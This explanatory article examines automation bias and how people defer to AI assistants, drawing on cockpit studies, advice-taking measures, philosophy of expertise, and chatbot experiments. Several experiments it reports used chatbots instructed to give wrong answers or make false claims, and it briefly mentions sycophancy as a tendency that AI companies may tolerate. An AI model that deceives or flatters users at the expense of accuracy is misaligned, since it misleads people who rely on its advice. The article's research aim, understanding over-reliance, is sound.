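# Automation bias and deference to AI systems that sound confident and remember the user

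## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking and judgement. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying how people work with cockpit computers. Much of the current interest concerns AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which converse with users and may act for them. These assistants run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text.

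At the end of August 2026, three novice hikers set out to climb Mount Shasta in northern California after relying heavily on Google's assistant, Gemini, for the route and packing list. The county sheriff's office later said Gemini's advice had left them with far less food and water than they needed. According to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), they left camp at 3 a.m. and reached the summit at about 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time. They lost the route coming down in the dark and spent the night in a steep canyon, one of them with an injured knee. Nick Meyers, who manages the Forest Service's climbing and avalanche centre on the mountain, said "I think they kind of turned their brains off", though he gave them credit for doing some research (Peterson, 2026, *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*).

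The hikers' case is messy because, although their packing advice came from an AI, they also overestimated their own fitness and kept climbing through the afternoon. It also doesn't show that such accidents are becoming common. Peterson reports that Meyers's office handles about a dozen rescues a year and that 2026 looked like an average year. In a clearer example from Meyers, his team met a camper who had pitched her tent near a "No Camping" sign and insisted she was allowed to because an AI had said so.

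### Deference, reliance and two kinds of error

Deference means adopting a judgement because of who or what gave it, rather than because one has weighed the reasons. A patient who takes a pill because a doctor prescribed it is deferring, usually sensibly. Reliance means acting on a system's advice. Over-reliance means acting on wrong advice, and under-reliance means ignoring correct advice.

Automation bias and over-reliance overlap, but automation bias concerns how someone reached a decision, while over-reliance depends on whether the advice was good. A hiker who checks an AI's packing list against two guidebooks, finds the same mistake in both, and runs out of water has over-relied, even though she checked. A driver who follows the satnav without thinking and arrives safely has made no error, but he has still relied on it instead of his own judgment. Experimenters can usually observe only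 what people did with good and bad advice and have to infer how they decided, so the design of the experiment matters a lot.

Definitions of automation bias vary. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy report from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as the tendency to rely too much on AI systems. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, count as over-reliance both adopting a wrong output and handing over a task that the person should have kept. They stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind, and people also act on advice for other reasons, such as saving time. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, review several experiments in which what people said about their trust in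 a machine was a poor guide to how they used it. A survey that asks people whether they trust AI therefore does not measure reliance.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is doing something wrong because the system recommended it, as the camper did beside the sign. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If Gemini's plan left out the noon turnaround and the hikers therefore assumed there was no such rule, they made an omission error. Omission errors are harder for the person making them to notice because there is no bad instruction to look back on.

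### The cockpit experiments

By the 1990s, airliners' computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and diagnosing faults. The aviation industry and its regulators had pushed for this automation because human error was behind so many accidents. Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, suspected that the computers were removing some errors and creating others. In *Automation bias*, a study of airline-type cockpits, they and their colleagues defined the bias as the omission and commission errors that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

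Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a trial in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the crew-alerting display showed a false engine-fire alert. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

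People also miss things and make hasty decisions without computers, so that result doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the automation. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tried to find out with a direct comparison, published in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail.

Eighty undergraduates each flew a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a circle lined up with a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and other buttons when the needle on a gauge entered a red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that displayed a message when one of these events occurred and recommended a response. The other half had only the map and the gauges.

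The eight runs, each a little more than eight minutes long, included 100 events in total. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. It gave no prompt for six events where the instruments called for action, and for another six it made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. The experimenters had warned the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and had told them that the instruments were always right, so ambiguous evidence could not explain why a student followed a false prompt.

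| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 on which the aid gave no prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| False prompts obeyed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The second row is the strongest evidence in the experiment, because both groups faced the same six events and only one group had an aid. The 65% rate for commission errors is striking but has no such comparison, because the other group had no aid to obey. Nearly a quarter of the aided students obeyed all six false prompts. The students did this even though they thought the aid was fallible. On average, they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure for its directives was 94%.

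The last row shows that the students with the aid did better overall, which people who cite this experiment as a warning tend to leave out. Students without the aid got about 16 of the 88 ordinary events wrong, while those with it got only about five wrong. The aided students also made more than six mistakes on the 12 events where the aid failed. The aid therefore reduced the total number of mistakes but concentrated the remaining ones in the events where it failed. Whether it is worth using depends on how often it fails and how serious the resulting mistakes are. In this simulator, it failed on 12 of 100 events, and mistakes had no consequences.

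Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to a real cockpit. The participants were students fulfilling a course requirement, although the engine-fire trial suggests that professionals are susceptible too. Skitka also scored an omission error only when a student did nothing, so pressing the wrong button counted as noticing the event. This probably explains part of why the unaided students had an error rate of only 3% on the six critical events but did much worse on the ordinary ones.

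### Measuring how far advice moves people

Cockpit experiments count errors, but they cannot show how far a particular piece of advice shifted a participant's opinion, because participants don't commit to an opinion before receiving the advice. The judge–advisor experiment measures this shift by having a person (the "judge") answer a question, receive advice, and then revise the answer if they wish. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* traces the framework to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. The advisor was originally another person, but the method works just as well with an algorithm.

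Where the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the adviser's estimate that one moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a person guesses that a jar holds 40 coins, sees an adviser's estimate of 80, and settles on 70, the weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 30/40 = 0.75. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had moved to 80. When the advice equals the first guess, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, so those trials can't be used to measure influence.

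If the judge's and adviser's errors are independent and neither estimate tends to be too high or too low, the best weight to give the advice depends only on how noisy each estimate is. Let J be the variance of the judge's errors (their average squared size) and A the variance of the adviser's. Giving the advice weight w produces an error variance of (1 − w)²J + w²A, which is smallest when w = J / (J + A). For two equally good estimators, the best weight is 0.5, a plain average. A weight of 0.75 is best when the adviser's error variance is a third of the judge's.

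People usually move less than halfway from their own view towards an adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards those with a neutral description and 48% towards those whose description suggested good quality. Participants' age, gender and cultural individualism made no detectable difference. Psychologists call the general tendency to overweight one's own view egocentric discounting.

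Judge–advisor experiments find that people give advice too little weight, whereas people in the cockpit studies gave the machine too much. The method may partly explain the difference. A judge works out an answer and writes it down before receiving any advice, which the student in the simulator had not done. Most people who ask an AI assistant a question haven't done so either. If this explanation is right, judge–advisor experiments will tend to understate how much people defer when they ask before thinking the question through.

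An average weight can also hide what individuals do. Love and colleagues point out that a mean of 0.3, a typical result, could come from people who always move 30% of the way toward the advice, or equally from people who ignore it on 70% of trials and adopt it completely on the other 30%. Earlier researchers who plotted individual responses found clusters at 0, 0.5 and 1, which means a mixture of keeping one's own estimate, averaging it with the advice, and adopting the advice outright. In Love and colleagues' own experiment, 89 people judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display with a machine's help, and simple averaging described most of them best. The distinction matters for automation bias because people who average are still using their own estimates, which people who adopt the advice outright have dropped.

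Many decisions, such as whether to order a biopsy, have no middle ground. For these, researchers use the switch rate (Ibrahim and colleagues call it the "switch fraction"), which is how often people abandon their first answer and adopt the advice. It is naturally counted over cases where the first answer and the advice disagreed. Agreement with the AI would be a poor substitute, because a person who agrees may have reached the same answer alone.

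### Why there has to be a right answer

Neither the weight of advice nor the switch rate measures over-reliance by itself. In the jar example, the person's move from 40 to 70 gives a weight of advice of 0.75 however many coins the jar holds. If it holds 85, the move cut her error from 45 to 15. If it holds 45, the move raised her error from 5 to 25.

The switch rate also doesn't distinguish between following good advice and following bad advice. If a radiologist's first reading differs from an AI's on 20 scans and she changes her mind on eight of them, her switch rate is 40%. But if the AI was wrong on ten of the 20, and six of her eight switches were among those ten, she followed bad advice 60% of the time and good advice 20% of the time. She would have done better to ignore the AI, even though a 40% switch rate looks like healthy caution. Detecting this requires knowing what the scans really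 showed. Researchers who want to measure over-reliance therefore use questions with known answers, and report separately what people did when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

Measures that require a known correct answer exclude many of the questions people ask AI assistants, such as whether to leave a job or forgive a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging such cases by outcomes: if a person relied on the model and did not get the result she wanted, that would count as over-reliance. This would extend measurement to personal advice, but outcomes depend partly on luck. The measure would count someone who followed sound advice and was unlucky as over-relying, and would miss someone who followed foolish advice and was lucky.

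### From the alarm to the assistant

The cockpit aid was very simple. It produced a short message about one event, and the instrument that could confirm or refute the message was on the same screen. An AI assistant differs in ways that affect both the bias and how it is measured.

A fire alert is true or false, but a chatbot's 400-word answer may contain nine sound statements and one bad one, and a reader can accept its general direction while rejecting a detail. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that the unit of reliance is then unclear. It could be the whole answer, a sentence, or perhaps just the way the answer framed the problem. Omission errors become especially hard to count because, while Skitka and her colleagues knew which six events their aid would miss, there is no comparable list of everything a chatbot might have mentioned about Mount Shasta.

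A pilot can learn over the years which alarms on a particular aircraft are unreliable. This is harder with an AI assistant because it covers every subject. The user gets tax rules, song lyrics and drug interactions from the same source in the same fluent style, and its accuracy on one of these is weak evidence about the others. The user also seldom has a separate instrument to compare with the answer. Checking means leaving the conversation to find another source, which takes effort that the assistant was supposed to save.

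An alarm cannot reply to a sceptical pilot, but an AI assistant can give reasons, counter objections and rephrase its case until the user gives in. This makes persuasion possible. Persuasion is a change in what someone believes after an exchange, and it can occur without any change in what they do. Deferring also becomes harder to distinguish from weighing reasons, because the assistant now supplies the reasons. Researchers can extend the judge–advisor design to study these exchanges. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) put a live chat of up to five minutes between the first and final answers, and found that it swayed people more than a bare hint did.

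Finally, the assistant may have memory, meaning that the product stores information about the user from past conversations and gives it to the model in later ones. The monitoring aid gave every student the same prompts, but an assistant with memory can tailor its answers to a person's job, worries and opinions. Two people who ask the same question may then get different advice. An experiment that gives every participant the same wrong answer will miss any automation bias that this tailoring adds.

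## Why do people defer to machines, and when are they right to?

People often defer to machines because checking takes effort and usually changes nothing. For the students in Skitka's flight simulator, glancing at a gauge took time away from the joystick and would nearly always have confirmed the aid's recommendation.

Suppose a system is right with probability p, a check catches a mistake with probability d, an uncaught mistake wastes L minutes, and a check takes c minutes. Checking saves time on average only if (1 − p) × d × L > c. If an uncaught mistake wastes an hour and checks catch four mistakes in five, checking a system that is right 80% of the time saves an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 60 = 9.6 minutes, which justifies a five-minute check. If the system is right 95% of the time, the same check saves only 2.4 minutes, less than it takes. So someone who checks a more accurate system less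 may be behaving sensibly. Stein adds in an opinion essay, *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, that verifying an AI's output can easily take longer than generating it.

Other lapses involve no such calculation. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, as they did in Skitka's simulator. Someone whose attention has drifted may not start checking again when the stakes rise, because she never decided that checking was a waste of time. She also stops finding mistakes, so the system's record looks better to her than it is.

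People who do examine an answer often judge it by surface features such as fluency and length. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a three-round exercise in which evaluators looked for errors in chatbots' answers and recognised fewer errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible. It also cites evidence that longer answers raise users' confidence even when they are less accurate. Technical words probably have a similar effect, because a reader who doesn't understand a sentence can't find the mistake in it and has to rely on her general impression.

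Explanations can also mislead people. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that adding an explanation increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). People relied less on incorrect answers when the answer gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on the step-by-step reasoning that some assistants display, suggests that a chatbot's human-like language encourages users to rely on its text instead of verifying the facts.

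Judging people's knowledge by their fluency and confidence works fairly well. Someone who talks fluently and at length about drug interactions has usually studied them, because it is hard to learn to talk that way without learning the subject. A language model writes just as smoothly about things it gets wrong, so its fluency and confident tone are much weaker evidence of knowledge.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

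People often refuse to follow machines, even though these explanations suggest they would be eager to. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people act as business school admissions officers. They had to forecast how well past students had done, using real application data. They then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus on ten more students. Before choosing, some had watched the model make 15 forecasts and had seen the true result each time.

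Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were much less likely to bet on it, even though its forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own earned $1.38. Across five studies, the human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90–97% larger on a task about airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both the human and the model perform, 83% saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. People seem to forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's. In the first study, average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. Seeing their own forecasts miss did not change people's confidence in themselves by a statistically detectable amount.

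*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite result four years later. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 earlier participants, which was one pound off the true weight. People who thought it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. Those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. When Logg and her colleagues asked researchers in the field to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, the researchers expected participants to rely more on advice from people.

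Even a weight of 0.45 was too low, because the average of 415 guesses is far less noisy than one person's guess and should get well over half the weight.

The two findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, Dietvorst's participants who had not watched any forecasts chose the model more often than their own judgment. Seeing the algorithm make mistakes put people off. Everyday users of an AI assistant seldom see its mistakes so clearly, because nobody shows them the true answer after every reply. They may therefore keep trusting an assistant that would have lost their trust in Dietvorst's laboratory. Logg and colleagues also found a weaker preference for the algorithm when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's.

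Two large reviews have since examined what else leads people to accept or resist AI. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, pooled 163 studies covering 93 kinds of decision. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people preferred AI only if they thought it was more capable than humans and that the task didn't require attention to the individual. They tended to accept it for detecting fraud and resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they doubted it could understand their circumstances. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this resistance depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it.

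If Qin and Lu's account is right, giving an assistant memory removes one of the two objections. An assistant that can recall a user's illness, job and family no longer seems impersonal, so people should be more willing to follow it on the questions where they have preferred a human. This could happen even if the advice doesn't improve.

### How can a novice judge an expert?

Whether people like a machine's advice is a separate question from whether they should take it. Philosophers have long studied the second question as it applies to human experts. Someone who needs an expert is badly placed to recognise one.

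Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and cannot use her own opinions to decide between them. He lists five kinds of evidence she might still have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

Experts' arguments give a novice only limited help in deciding whom to trust. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. She can still judge indirectly from how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other has no reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quickness and smoothness are poor signs of expertise, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. This evidence is weaker still with an AI assistant, which can reply fluently to almost any objection, including a sound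 one.

Credentials and interests are easier to apply to AI. Like a diploma, benchmark scores give some evidence of competence, although a good average doesn't show how well the model will answer a particular user's question. As an example of bias, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies that sell AI assistants want users to come back, which gives them some reason to tolerate sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

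Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and he explains how she can use them without expertise. Only specialists can predict a solar eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens on the day. A source that repeatedly gets such predictions right has shown that it knows something. Some AI advice is tested in this way, because the user can see whether a recipe works or code runs. But much of it is never tested. For example, someone who takes an assistant's advice to settle a lawsuit will not find out what the court would have awarded.

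### Can an AI be an authority?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that when the novice has good evidence that a source is better than she is, she should replace her own view with the source's. Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, sets out her central claim, called pre-emption, that the authority's belief "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". A novice who receives a doctor's diagnosis, for example, sets her own hunches aside instead of weighing them alongside it. She is justified in doing so by her own careful judgement that beliefs she takes from the authority will survive her later reflection better than beliefs she works out for herself.

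Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense, so on her account an AI would not need a mind to be one. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), however, argue in *Experts or Authorities* that AI systems cannot be experts, because expertise requires understanding, and that they can have at most a weak kind of authority in some contexts. Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that an authority must be something that people can hold accountable, which rules out language models.

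On the other side, Rico Hauswald argues that an AI can be an authority in a functional sense. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises his view as being that an AI resembles human authorities in the gap in knowledge between it and its users, its opacity, and their deference to it. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) think that an AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

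People trust thermometers even though thermometers don't understand heat. But understanding and accountability are also useful. A doctor who could lose her licence has a motive to admit when a case is beyond her competence, and her patient can take some comfort from that. Users of an instrument rely instead on knowing its limits. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* calls a tool a legitimate authority for a task when people sufficiently understand what it can and cannot do, and gives the calculator as an example of a tool to which many people grant authority. Few users understand a chatbot's limits that well, and that seems a better reason to hesitate before deferring to it than its lack of a mind.

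### When overriding the adviser helps

The case for pre-emption, which means letting a source's judgement replace your own, rests on what Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the track-record argument. If the source is reliably better than you, mixing your own judgement into its verdicts risks making them worse.

Take questions with two possible answers and an adviser who is right with probability p. The user overrides a share h of its wrong answers, which makes them right, and a share f of its right answers, which makes them wrong. Her accuracy is then

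p + (1 − p)h − pf

This exceeds p only if (1 − p)h > pf, which means h/f > p/(1 − p). For an adviser who is right 90% of the time, p/(1 − p) is 9. The user must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, because the adviser gives nine right answers for every wrong one.

| Out of 100 questions, with p = 0.9 | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Total right |
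|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the adviser | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides 50% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones | 81 | 5 | 86 |
| Overrides 50% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones | 85.5 | 5 | 90.5 |

The user in the second row catches half of the adviser's mistakes and rejects only one sound answer in ten, yet she would be more accurate if she always followed the adviser. The user in the third row gains half a percentage point by overriding it. If the adviser's accuracy improves to 99%, the ratio has to exceed 99 for overriding to help, and the third-row user's overrides would lower accuracy from 99% to below 95%.

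A user who overrides the adviser every time she disagrees with it gives her own answer to every question, so she is only as accurate as she would have been without advice. If she is less accurate than the adviser, overriding can therefore help her only if she does it selectively, when she has some special reason to think the adviser is wrong. The professionals in one of Logg's experiments may have failed to do this. They made forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

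Lange nevertheless rejects pre-emption and describes special reasons for overriding an AI. A user should not defer if the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved itself, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if she knows something that the AI plausibly did not consider. For example, a hiker might see fresh snow on a path that her assistant called clear. In such cases the AI is probably much less accurate than it is on average, so overriding it is far more likely to correct a mistake than to create one. Otherwise, Lange says, the user should defer.

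In most cases, then, Lange's user does the same thing as Zagzebski's, but she keeps her own reasons in mind so that she can notice the exceptions. Other philosophers have also resisted replacing one's own reasons entirely. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and argues that it has problematic results, and Jennifer Lackey, in *To preempt or not to preempt*, denies that one should always replace one's reasons or always add to them. Lange thinks AI makes the dangers worse because its successes can lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know, and because it shows few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people spot an unreliable expert. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an AI's unexplained verdict also has no grounds for her diagnosis.

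Some evidence supports Lange's view. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning. But Lange's policy requires people to stay alert to rare exceptions, and they lose that alertness when a system is usually right and they have other things to do. Lange also concludes that few current systems qualify for default deference. A system would have to show sustained accuracy in its field, allow continuing checks of its reliability, and give users a way to detect the exceptions. Some narrow medical-imaging tools come close, but a general assistant that only becomes more accurate meets just the first requirement.

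### Unequal stakes

The arithmetic so far treats every mistake as equally bad. Let B be the benefit of correcting a wrong answer and C the cost of spoiling a right one. Overriding then pays if

h/f > [p/(1 − p)] × (C/B)

A hypothetical app tells foragers whether a mushroom is edible or poisonous, and each verdict is right 90% of the time. Throwing away a good mushroom is a loss of 1 unit, and eating a poisonous one is a loss of 100. A forager overrides half of the app's wrong verdicts and a tenth of its right ones. These are the same rates as in the second row of the table, where she would have done better to follow the adviser.

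Of 100 mushrooms that the app calls edible, ten are poisonous. Suppose eating a poisonous mushroom counts as 100 units of harm and throwing away a good one counts as 1. Eating all 100 then does 1,000 units of harm. When the forager overrides the app on some of them, she eats five of the poisonous ones and throws away nine good ones, for a total of 509. Her accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, but the harm falls by nearly half.

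Now take 100 mushrooms that the app labels poisonous, of which ten are edible. If she obeys, she wastes ten meals, for a loss of 10. If she overrides the app as before, she rescues five meals but eats nine poisonous mushrooms, for a loss of 905. So she should question the app when it labels a mushroom edible and obey it when it labels one poisonous, even though her skill and the app are the same in both cases. A sensible user checks more carefully when a mistake would do more harm, but there are signs that many people don't. A 2022 study by Kapania and colleagues, also cited in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, found that users in India often treated AI judgements as correct and safe whatever the stakes.

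### When everyone asks the same adviser

A user who has weighed all this and decided to defer may be right to. But when millions of people sensibly defer to the same model, they can all end up making the same mistakes.

When people defer blindly to an adviser, their agreement no longer counts as a second opinion. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and asks how much their agreement adds to his word. He answers with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. When an adviser who is right 90% of the time on two-option questions endorses a claim, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a claim that started at even odds is now 90% likely to be true. If a second adviser is equally accurate and her errors are independent, her agreement multiplies the odds by nine again and raises the probability to about 99%.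 A blind follower of the first adviser would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so the ratio for his agreement is 1 and it adds nothing. The same holds for someone who follows the first adviser 80% of the time, provided he is as likely to follow when the adviser is wrong as when the adviser is right.

Someone who checks her assistant's answer with a colleague may get the same model's answer twice. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A copied opinion can carry some information. A colleague's agreement gives a reason to trust the answer if she chose her assistant after testing it on similar questions, but very little reason if she uses whichever one came with her phone.

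Deferring to a model can also make a group less accurate, even when it makes each member more accurate. Suppose a committee of 25 people decides yes-or-no questions by majority vote. If each member is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because members who are wrong are usually outvoted. If they all instead follow a model that is right 90% of the time, the committee's accuracy drops to 90%, because they are all wrong on the same questions. No member can fix this by trying to be more accurate herself, since going back to her own judgement would make her wrong three times as often.

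Real committees lose less than this because their members have read the same books and trained under the same teachers, so their errors were never fully independent. Goldman makes the same point about experts who work in one field. A model also doesn't give every user the same answer, especially if it has memory. The less its mistakes overlap between users, the closer the group comes to having independent advisers.

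Shared mistakes matter even where there is no vote, because they happen at the same time. If a dozen parties on Mount Shasta each make their own planning mistakes, the rescue calls will probably be spread over the season. If one popular assistant starts leaving the turnaround time out of its plans, several of the calls could come on the same night.

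## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

The damage done by a popular assistant's mistake depends on how many of its users follow it. Researchers usually measure this by planting wrong answers and counting how many people adopt them. The results vary widely. In the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, 96% of people adopted a wrong answer when they had been unsure of their own and had seen the adviser get four questions right. The rate was 6% among people who had been sure of their own answer, had seen the adviser get four questions wrong, and received only a one-line hint.

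### A chatbot rigged to be wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Wharton researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has an intuitive wrong answer, and finding the right one takes a little thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20.

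In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and another 238 had a chat window next to each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 14. Shaw and Nave give the loss as 15 points in their abstract.

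Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. They gave this rating only once, at the end, so it can't show whether they felt equally sure of their right and wrong answers. In the third experiment, they rated each answer separately. Confidence averaged 82% on puzzles with the chatbot and 78% on a puzzle without it. Whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong made no detectable difference to their confidence.

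Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone gives a machine a specific job, such as a multiplication, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

The experiments don't directly measure whether people scrutinized the chatbot's answers. Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender if someone consulted the chatbot, got a wrong answer and submitted it. Some of these people may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing, which is easy when the mistake is one people tend to make on their own. The experiments therefore measure over-reliance, and surrender is a plausible explanation for it.

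### Why the press figures differ

Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) reported that people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time. Other press reports say 80%, and both numbers come from the same paper. In the first experiment, people followed 79.8% of the chatbot's wrong answers. The 73.2% figure pools all the experiments, which had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. It is lower mainly because one group in the third experiment, who earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right, followed only about 58% of the wrong answers.

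Both percentages count only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. In the first experiment, people consulted it on 52.8% of puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers they saw. They therefore followed wrong advice on about 42% of all the puzzles for which the chatbot's answer was wrong.

Neither percentage measures how many mistakes the chatbot caused, because people working alone got more than half of these puzzles wrong. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better guide, since it compares groups that Shaw and Nave formed at random. If the chatbot made no difference on puzzles where people didn't open it, the whole drop came from the 53% of puzzles where they did, and accuracy on those fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. Out of every 100 times that people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 times. Under this assumption, only about 27 of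 those 80 were mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

### Advisers with a track record

Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments could not predict which puzzles the chatbot would get wrong. Jones and colleagues gave their advisers a more consistent record, to see whether people would learn from it. In the first three experiments, students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four discussions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it disagreed with the student, whatever its record.

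In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each discussion. They had been very unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of 21%. The adviser persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong, even though this last group rated its reliability at an average of only 2.5 out of 7. The second experiment was the same except that students weren't told the correct answers. The adviser then persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of the three groups, so its record made no difference.

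The third experiment was a harder test because each of its 420 students ended with a question they had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the conditions replaced the discussion with a one-line hint stating what "the correct answer" was.

| Share of students who gave up a correct answer | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
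|---|---|---|
| Discussion, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Discussion, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, 48% of students followed the bad adviser and 38% followed the good one, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, students clearly learned which adviser to trust. This made those with a bad adviser much less likely to be misled, but it made those with a good adviser more likely to be misled by its first mistake. The good adviser's record had been perfect until then, so they had good reason to trust it, and two-thirds of them gave up an answer they had been almost certain of.

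Discussions changed more minds than hints did, 42% against 17% overall. But a good record also made the adviser's hints more persuasive, and on the researchers' main measure this effect was not significantly smaller than it was for discussions. The students may have learned to trust the adviser from how often it was right, as people do with a weather forecast, without developing any rapport with it.

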